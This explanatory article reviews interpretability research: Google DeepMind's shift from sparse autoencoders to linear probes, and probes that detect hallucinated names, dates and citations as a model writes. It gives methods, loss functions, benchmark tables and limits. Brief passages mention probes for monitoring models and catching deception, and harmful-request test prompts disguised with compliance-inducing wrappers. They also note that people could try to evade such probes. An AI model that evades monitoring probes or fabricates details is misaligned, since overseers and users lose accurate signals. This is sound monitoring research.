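# Hallucination probes and Neel Nanda's turn to pragmatic interpretability

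## Why did Neel Nanda's team come to prefer simple probes to sparse autoencoders?

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes as it writes and estimates, word by word, whether the model is making something up. In August 2025, Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi, Neel Nanda and three co-authors showed that such probes can flag invented names, dates and citations with little computation. Nanda's team had already begun moving from elaborate tools for explaining neural networks to simple ones that get a job done. It announced five months earlier, in March, that it was cutting back work on its most elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder, and the case it made then rests on other experiments.

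Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to work out what neural networks are doing from the numbers inside them. In a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that he had entered the field thinking researchers might one day understand everything important in a model. The team's two main goals, according to an early Google DeepMind progress update, were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on them.

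### Two ways of reading a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, or hidden states. In Gemma 2 9B, the open Google model used for much of the evidence here, each layer's list has 3,584 numbers. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers, but interpreting them is hard. Researchers have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the further the list of numbers lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

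A linear probe exploits this. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, records the activations h for each, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the rest. Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p reads as a probability. This is ordinary logistic regression, a method much older than language models. Researchers call such a probe "dense" because it can put weight on every entry of h.

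A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that takes in an activation h and tries to rebuild it from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set:

z = f(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list z has many more entries than h, often 16 to 64 times as many, and the function f sets nearly all of them to zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W₂, and the rebuilt activation ĥ adds up the directions of the few latents that are active. In the standard version, training minimises

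‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a great many activations. The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ fixes how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Researchers hoped that under this pressure each latent would settle on one concept that the model really uses.

Sparse latents do not always correspond to natural concepts. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of a model that represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is elephant". Since the second implies the first, an SAE can activate one fewer latent by leaving "starts with E" off whenever the word is "elephant". The resulting latent is sparse, but it represents words that start with E except for a list of exceptions, which is not a natural concept. SAEs also require a lot of storage and computing. By Nanda's account, the set his team released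 for the Gemma 2 models took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing as training GPT-3.

Researchers can build a classifier from an SAE by running the activation through it, selecting a few latents, and fitting a linear probe to those alone. They compare this "sparse" probe with a dense one using AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random text with the property being detected than to a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes probes easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a working detector would raise.

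### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, published their test on 26 March 2025 in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already be able to do something that simpler methods could not. So they looked for a task that people outside interpretability care about and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

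The team expected SAE probes to outperform dense probes out of distribution, that is, on data unlike the training data. Any classifier can learn spurious correlations, patterns that hold throughout the training data but fail elsewhere, and a dense probe has thousands of weights that can encode them. The team assumed that "harmful intent" would break down into a few simpler concepts, such as danger or violence, and that the SAE would have latents for them. A probe limited to those few latents would have little room to learn anything irrelevant, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

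The classifiers had to detect harmful requests from users, whether or not the model complied. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To disguise the prompts, the team wrapped harmful requests in the kind of text that gets models to comply, and embedded harmful-looking text in innocent tasks such as counting its words. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used other disguises, so that a classifier that had only learned the training disguises would fail. All the main results come from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

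The dense probes were nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Sparse probes on about 20 latents fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but contrary to the team's prediction, they did worse than the dense probes out of distribution.

Smith and colleagues first suspected that the comparison was unfair because the SAEs had been trained on general text and never on the model's own side of a conversation. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data brought no clear further gain. The team also fitted dense probes to the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. For the original SAEs, this lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 out of distribution, so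 the information lost in reconstruction mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the linear probes did "dramatically better", which is fair for the comparison with probes on single SAE latents. With five or more latents, though, the post says that most of the gap disappeared and a small one generally remained. The dense probes also benefited somewhat from the team's work with the SAE. While inspecting its latents, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways from the data before running the final comparison. A dense probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned the giveaways and generalised less well.

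### Over a hundred other tasks

A result on one task could be a fluke, but a month earlier, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), with Nanda as senior author, had tested the same idea much more broadly. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods on raw activations, including logistic regression.

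The researchers tested whether a practitioner would get a better final score by adding SAE probes to a set of other methods, then choosing the method that scored highest on validation data. Training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have unfairly favored SAEs. With plentiful, balanced data, adding SAE probes lowered the score slightly. This was unsurprising, since an SAE discards some information and a dense probe already works well with enough good data.

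SAEs were supposed to be most useful under hard conditions. The researchers cut training sets to as few as two examples, skewed the classes as far as 95 to 5, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight tasks they changed the test data instead, for example by translating it. Averaged across datasets, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression in every one of these conditions. Adding SAE probes to the set of available methods gave no meaningful gain when data were scarce or imbalanced. SAE probes came out ahead on 2.2% of individual datasets.

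A latent can look interpretable and still fail to generalize. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A person reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French too.

The study also tested an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers, who had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that gather information from every token of a prompt rather than only the last. The finding seemed to hold at first, as the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a decent way of gathering information across tokens. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), who said they had wanted SAEs to win, wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*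 that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to build a strong alternative.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, raised an objection that applies to both studies. Even if an SAE broke a model's activations down perfectly, with every latent meaningful and nothing missing, a sparse probe built on it might generalise no better than a dense one. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, not whether SAEs describe the model correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much the same in their list of limitations. Nanda replied that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they have to be useful on tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is such a task.

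Both seem to be right about different things. The experiments cannot show that SAEs fail to find a model's true concepts. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAE had missed the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept. But a team can decide what to work on for the next year without settling that, as long as it knows whether SAEs, which take more resources, do anything that simple probes cannot.

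### What the team decided

The DeepMind team called its own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Nanda likewise told Marks that several things together had changed his mind. Other groups had tried using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour, and had also found that simpler methods did better. Defects such as the "starts with E" problem kept turning up. The successes that included a fair comparison mostly looked contrived to the team; one involved stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in programming. The team argued that if SAEs were the great step forward the field had hoped for, it should not have been so hard to find good uses for them.

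Smith and colleagues said they would stop prioritising research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs, at least for a time, but would keep using SAEs for suitable tasks. They were open to returning to that research if someone made progress on the core defects. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless or tell others to drop them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written the post "slightly provocatively" to shift the field's attention, and that people had often misread it as saying SAEs do not work. He still valued them for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

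The team's enthusiasm for probes was partly accidental. The researchers had included them as a baseline for sparse autoencoders to beat, and were surprised by how well they detected harmful intent, which had seemed a complicated task. They concluded that developers could already use probes to monitor the most capable models cheaply. By July Nanda was calling himself "a big convert to probes", but he warned that people would be more impressed by the near-perfect score than they should be. People misusing a model may try to evade detection, and nobody had yet had much chance to try fooling the probes.

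### Evidence since the decision

The most interesting result on the other side is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which Nam Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025. Goodfire is an interpretability start-up, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to catch personal data such as names and addresses in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire could not train on real customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it trained its classifiers on synthetic messages and tested them on real traffic, which is a clear example of distribution shift.

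Here the SAE probes held up considerably better than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed them. A small language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure of recall and did better on another. In a separate comparison on data like the training data, the SAE probes did best on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English.

Goodfire's researchers had not expected their SAE classifier to win, and they offered several possible explanations. Their shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies, and their SAE had fewer latents relative to the size of the activations. They also classified single tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of their text was in Japanese, which the underlying model handles poorly. The result is also harder to compare with DeepMind's because the final classifiers were not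 linear. The SAE version used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and it drew on all the latents instead of a chosen few. So there is still little evidence that a handful of clean concepts generalises best, but SAE features can sometimes help a classifier out of distribution.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested something more basic, which was whether the usual scores show that an SAE has learned anything about the model. They trained ordinary SAEs and constrained ones, in which they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to random starting points. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 on how well another language model could describe their latents, and 0.69 against 0.72 on classification from individual latents. The two were about level on making targeted edits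 to a model's factual answers, at 0.73 against 0.72.

These figures are a little less damning than they look. The closest matches mostly came from the mildest restriction, which lets each latent's direction move until its cosine similarity with the random starting direction falls to 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a component of 0.6 along something new, so it can learn a good deal. With the directions frozen, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the reconstructions were much poorer. Only in classification did frozen directions do about as well as learned ones. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

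Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment leaves fewer open questions, because they knew the right answer in advance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and tested whether SAEs of exactly the right size could recover them. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The best recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of the method itself. The result fits the DeepMind team's advice from a year earlier to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, since it shows that an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well and still miss more than 90% of the features.

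## How were the hallucination probes built?

The DeepMind team's probes for harmful intent gave one score to a whole prompt. A single score is less useful for hallucinations, because long answers tend to mix true details with invented ones, and the reader would have to check every line to find the mistakes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) shows an answer that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote about the US Supreme Court case Riley v. California. The model gave the correct citation and petitioner's name, but it dated the shooting behind the case more than eight months too late and made up a name for the victim.

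Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, measured this mixture in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They split each biography into about 120 short units of meaning and found that 15% of them were wrong. One sentence, for example, gave the right date of birth but the wrong birthplace. Errors were four times as common in the last six words of a sentence as in the first six.

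### Existing ways to catch invented details

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that a model computes anyway as it chooses each token. Perplexity, for a single token, is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, so a token with probability 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. Token entropy looks at all the tokens the model could have written:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Both scores take almost no compute, but they don't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. A model can split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any uncertainty about the capital of France.

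When Yeh and colleagues scored the biographies with Llama 3 8B, entropy and token probability each reached an AUC of only 0.57. At the best threshold, fewer than one in five of the flagged units were wrong, which is little better than flagging every unit. But the test was hard because Llama was scoring text that a different model had written.

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by comparing meanings. In the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe for models that don't reveal their probabilities, the model answers the same question several times, usually ten. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the score is

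SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model gives someone's year of birth as 1941 in six answers, 1943 in three and 1950 in one. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The score is 0 if all ten answers give the same year, however they phrase it, and 2.30 if all ten give different years.

The method detects arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. It misses errors that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception, for example, may repeat it ten times and score 0. The method can also raise false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method treated these as different meanings.

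Sampling also takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one answer, according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. To avoid this, they trained linear probes to predict, from the hidden states of one answer, whether semantic entropy would be high. This needs no fact-checked labels, because the training target comes from the model's own samples. But a probe trained this way isn't trained to flag consistent errors, and it did not perform as well as full sampling. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) introduced a score that needs only one pass through the model and performs about as well as sampling methods on eight question-answering benchmarks, so repeated sampling may no longer be worth the extra computation, at least for short answers.

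Semantic entropy is harder to apply to long answers. If a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, one version may describe the person's family and the next their career, so the versions differ even when the model has little uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions and sampled answers to those. Obeso and colleagues used a simpler adaptation for their comparison. They cut the text off just before the detail in question, had the model continue it ten times, and grouped the continuations. This version may be weaker because the continuations can still be about different things. For example, "She was born" can be followed by a date or a place.

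Other methods look for evidence outside the model. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. SAFE, a later system, checks claims with Google Search. According to *VERISCORE* (2024), a language model first extracts the claims, then rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, then decides whether it is worth checking before the search begins.

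Checking text against outside sources can catch errors that a model repeats with complete confidence, but it is slow and can cost far more than writing the text. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the average checking cost.

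### From claims to entities

Obeso and colleagues wanted to detect errors while a model was still writing, which rules out searching the web for every claim. Instead, they used web search once, in advance, to label a large set of answers, then trained probes to predict those labels from activations.

For this to work, each label has to belong to particular tokens. Claim checkers make that difficult because they rewrite the text. For example, a biography may give the date and place of birth in one sentence, which a checker turns into separate statements such as "He was born in Ramos Mejia." That exact statement may not appear in the biography, so a verdict on it does not show which tokens are wrong. A name or a date has a definite first and last token, and a detector can check it as soon as the model has written it, before the sentence ends.

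The researchers therefore followed Yeh and colleagues in looking for entity-level hallucinations, which are specific details, such as names, dates and citations, that the model has made up or got wrong. A real person credited with someone else's discovery also counts, because the detail has to be correct in its context. They justified this narrower target by arguing that false claims usually contain an invented or misused entity.

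Some errors don't fit this scheme. In one marked passage, a model wrote that Senator Henry Jackson's opposition prevented ratification by the US Senate. The Senate and the senator are real, so any error would lie in how the sentence connects them. In such cases the labelling system often marked the whole phrase, so "entity" is a loose term here. Half of the marked passages were five tokens or shorter, but about a tenth had 13 or more.

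### Labelling by web search

The researchers started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for factual answers, and added about ten times as many new ones, which they named LongFact++. A language model generated most of the new questions, 20 on each of 1,000 narrow topics. The rest asked for biographies of notable people, text with references, or the background to landmark US court cases. The researchers chose famous cases because models often refused to answer questions about obscure ones, and a refusal contains almost nothing to label.

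Every question ended with a request for as many specific details as possible. This produced plenty of hallucinations to train the probes on, but presumably also gave the answers more names and numbers than most everyday answers have.

Five open models then wrote long answers for training. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 8,000 each, and models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral wrote 2,000 each. The researchers added 3,000 short answers to trivia questions, for a total of about 25,000 examples. They trained the main probes, which were for the two Llama models, on all of them, so they recorded each Llama model's activations as it read other models' answers as well as its own.

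Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, labelled the long answers. It copied out each entity word for word, searched the web for evidence, and labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers told it to ignore small technicalities and find "things that the model has clearly bullshitted". Claude sometimes hallucinated passages that were not in the answer, so the researchers discarded any that they could not match to the original text.

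The researchers counted claims labeled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinations. In the Riley answer, Llama wrote that the police had seized a BlackBerry Curve 8330. Claude found sources that mentioned a phone but none that specified which phone it was, so the detail became a positive example. It is reasonable to guess that a small model's unconfirmed claims are false, but this rule means that the probes learned to flag some details that are merely hard to confirm.

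To check Claude's labels, the researchers had a person independently look up 50 entities. The person agreed with Claude on 84% of them, although with so small a sample the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. In a larger test, the researchers had a language model rephrase passages from Wikipedia and plant 904 errors in them. Claude caught 729 of these, or 80.6%, and the ones it missed were all details it had not picked out for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities it picked out. The researchers warn that real hallucinations may be harder to verify than altered facts from Wikipedia.

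The effect of these mistakes depends on how often the models hallucinate. If 15 of every 100 details were false, as in the ChatGPT biographies, a labeller with these error rates would flag about 12 of the false details and 13 true ones. If 40 were false, it would flag 32 of them and nine or ten true ones. Small models pressed for details probably invent more than ChatGPT did, so a larger share of the flagged details is likely to be false than in the first case, but the labels still contain many errors. Relabelling 224 test answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, raised the probes' AUC by only about 0.01, so the choice between the two labellers matters little, though they could share some mistakes.

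Labelling one long answer took 45 seconds and cost about $0.70, so labelling the 22,000 used for training cost roughly $15,000. Training even the more elaborate kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B took less than two hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

Obeso and colleagues released the labelled data, so other researchers do not have to pay to produce it again. For instance, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used it to train probes on Qwen 2.5 7B. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make such labels more reliable by having a model critique each answer several times, so that the labels depend less on any one critique.

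### Training the probe

The basic detector is an ordinary linear probe that gives, for each token i, the probability pᵢ that the token belongs to a hallucination. It uses the activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each token has 4,096 activations at that layer, so the probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token. This adds almost no computation to running the model itself, which has some eight billion weights.

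The difficulty in training is that Claude's labels cover whole passages, while the mistake may lie in a single token. In the researchers' example, Claude marks the phrase "born in 2002" as false, but only the last token, "02", is actually wrong. To handle this they combined two measures of error, both based on binary cross-entropy. For a probability p, this is −ln p if the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) if it is not, so a confident wrong answer costs the most. The full loss is

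L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

The first sum, the token loss, runs over every token in the answer. Each token has the label of the marked passage it belongs to, or "not hallucinated" if it lies outside them all. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside marked passages and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words would otherwise outweigh the entities. The second sum, the span-maximum loss, runs over the marked passages s and uses only the highest score in each.

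Made-up scores show the difference. Suppose that one probe reacts only to the wrong token and another reacts mildly to the whole phrase. Leaving out the weight of 10, their losses are:

| Probe | "born" | "in" | "20" | "02" | Token loss | Span-maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 0.11 |
| Vague | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.51 |

The token loss strongly favours the vague probe because it penalises the precise one for giving low scores to "born" and "in", even though neither word is wrong. The span-maximum loss favours the precise probe because, when a passage is correct, it pushes down the highest score and with it every other score in the passage. It therefore penalises a probe that reacts to the words "born in" whenever the date is right.

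The span maximum works less well at the start of training, when the probe's scores mean little and the highest one may fall on any token. The researchers therefore raised ω gradually from 0 to 1. The probe first learns a rough classification from every token through the token loss, and the span-maximum loss then refines it.

Once this schedule brings ω to 1, tokens outside the marked passages no longer affect the loss, so nothing directly penalizes the probe for flagging ordinary words. Goodfire later reused the LongFact++ prompts for a system on Google's Gemma that has two probes, one to find passages that might be wrong and another to judge them.

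### LoRA probes

A linear probe can only use what the model already represents at the chosen layer, so Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probes, which adjust the layers before the probe. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter would add about 131,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million. The researchers trained the adapters and the probe together.

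The adapters improve detection, but they also change what the model writes. The researchers tried to limit this by adding a penalty to the loss:

L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_penalty

They tested two penalties, the ordinary next-token training loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. To see how much the model had changed, they had GPT-4.1 choose between answers from the adapted and original versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A win rate of 50% means that neither version is better. They also ran MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

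| Detector | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.50 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, the adapters made the model clearly worse. A strong KL penalty removed the damage and kept nearly all the gain in detection, and the researchers recommend it for practical use. But most of their experiments used the weak next-token penalty, which left the win rate at 34.4%. The main LoRA scores therefore come from adapters that would noticeably harm a model's writing, although the KL result suggests a harmless version would score almost as well. An operator could also generate text with the original model and detect hallucinations with an adapted copy, but that would mean running a second model.

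With a weak penalty and the probe attached to the last layer, the adapted models sometimes became more cautious. When asked about collagen for knee arthritis, the original Llama 3.1 8B listed studies with full journal details. The adapted version also cited studies, but in the reference list it wrote that it could not find them. The researchers had trained the adapters only to help detect hallucinations, and they present these cases as anecdotes.

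## How well do the probes work, and where do they fail?

Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on new answers, scoring each name, date or other detail by its highest-scoring token. They measured how well these scores separated false details from true ones on four sets of questions. LongFact has questions that need long factual answers, like most of the training questions. HealthBench has medical questions that the researchers kept out of training. TriviaQA has short trivia questions. MATH has mathematics problems. Their solutions may contain no names or dates, so the researchers took the highest score anywhere in each solution and checked whether it predicted a wrong final answer. The table gives the AUC of each method.

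| Questions | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
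| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes did much better than the other methods on long answers. The paper's abstract reports an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, both for the 70B model on LongFact. The 0.90 is for the LoRA probe, which also changes the model's earlier layers. The plain linear probe scored 0.87, so most of the gain over semantic entropy doesn't require LoRA.

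Both kinds of probe did as well on the unfamiliar medical questions as on LongFact. Earlier probes had transferred less well. In 2024, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on three tasks in which a model has to stick to information it is given, and found that the probes generalised poorly from one task to another (*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*).

With the 8B model, token entropy, which takes almost no compute, beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH. The LoRA probe had the highest AUC in every row.

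The long-answer results may somewhat overstate how well the probes work. Claude labelled both the training answers and the long test answers, so a probe could score higher by learning Claude's habits, such as marking obscure details as unconfirmed. The entropy methods had no training, so they could not do this. TriviaQA and MATH are a better check because they have answer keys. With the 70B model, the linear probe beat the best entropy score by 0.11 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on MATH, compared with 0.15 on LongFact and 0.23 on HealthBench. The smaller leads on TriviaQA and MATH are probably partly because entropy works better when there is only one answer to be uncertain about.

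The researchers did not compare the probes with a fact-checker that searches the web. The labels came from web search, so such a fact-checker would have been graded against the output of its own method. The results show that probes beat other methods that rely on the model alone, but not how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a probe over a fact-checker.

The researchers made TriviaQA easier by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, which removed the borderline cases. A probe could therefore score well by recognising unfamiliar questions, without telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports such an effect for HARP, another detector that reads hidden states. Part of HARP's AUC on TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, came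 from differences between questions rather than between answers.

### What the probes pick up on

If a model's activations contain signs that a detail is false, the model might be able to report this when asked. To test this, Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from a model's finished answer back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no. They used only sentences whose labelled details were all true or all false. This worked fairly well on TriviaQA, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89, but the AUCs for long answers were only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning the models to answer this yes-or-no question correctly helped only slightly, which surprised the researchers.

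Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long biographies, because trivia questions come with known answers, while Claude has to check the biographies. But linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below those trained on short ones. The more expensive long-answer labels therefore seem to be necessary.

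Each model's LoRA probe also worked on text written by the other four models, with an AUC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. When Llama reads an answer by Mistral's model, Llama hasn't made anything up, so the probe must be using something available to a reader, such as whether a detail fits what the reading model has learned, or whether it is the kind of detail that models often get wrong. This is evidence against the idea that a probe detects a model's private doubt at the moment the model makes something up.

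Two patterns suggest that a probe's accuracy depends on what its model knows. Probes on larger models were better detectors, and all the probes were more accurate on text from smaller models. The researchers' explanation for the second pattern is that a large model may state true facts that a small model never learned, so the small model's probe is worse at classifying them as true. The comparison between large and small detectors isn't quite fair, though, because adapters of the same rank have more weights in a larger model.

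Because probes transfer between models, an operator could use an open model to check text from a closed one whose activations they can't access. The open model would have to process all the text separately, so this would take more compute than probing the model that wrote it. Training data also transfers between models. A probe on Mistral's 24B model did about as well after training on answers by Llama 3.1 8B as after training on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02.

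### From AUC to false alarms

AUC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Obeso and colleagues also report recall at 10% false positives, which is the share of false details a detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. On LongFact with the 70B model, recall was 72% for the LoRA probe, 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. On MATH with the same model, the linear probe did better than the LoRA probe, catching 69% of the wrong solutions compared with 65%.

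Suppose a detector has 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, and 100 of every 1,000 details are invented. It will catch 70 of the invented details and also flag 90 of the 900 true ones, so more than half of its 160 alarms will be false.

A larger share of the alarms is correct when more of the model's details are false. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check nearly five million details in answers by Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, to prompts that demanded specifics. Gemini labelled 23% of them false. At that rate, the same detector would raise 161 correct alarms and 77 false ones per 1,000 details. Each answer had about 65 details, so the detector would raise roughly ten correct alarms and five false ones per answer, and miss four or five errors.

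These calculations assume that the operator can find the threshold that gives 10% false positives. Researchers can calculate it from the test data afterwards, but an operator has to set it in advance, and a threshold that works on one kind of text may not work on another. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) compares several token-level detectors by AUC and by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector with the best AUC had a sharply lower F1 on Gemma 4 26B because its threshold did not carry over between datasets.

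Errors in the labels add further uncertainty. When Claude misses a false detail and the probe catches it, the evaluation counts a false alarm. But if the probe has learned to repeat Claude's mistakes, the evaluation counts them as correct. The first effect understates the probe's accuracy and the second overstates it, and nobody has measured which is larger.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Obeso and colleagues also tried using a probe to interrupt a model's answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used a LoRA probe with the strong penalty that keeps the model's writing intact. If any token scored above 0.5, the system replaced the answer with an admission such as "I don't know".

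Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. Per 100 questions, the effect was:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe blocked 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. This is far worse than on TriviaQA, where the 70B model's LoRA probe caught 95% of wrong answers with a 10% false positive rate. This test is harder than the TriviaQA one in at least two ways. The researchers did not remove questions that the model answers inconsistently, and any token could trigger the alarm, not only those in the answer.

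Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero, the probe improves the total score once a wrong answer deducts more than about a quarter of a point. Above a penalty of about one point, the model would do better never to answer, because even with the probe it gives nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The probe therefore isn't good enough for uses where a mistake does much more harm than a correct answer does good.

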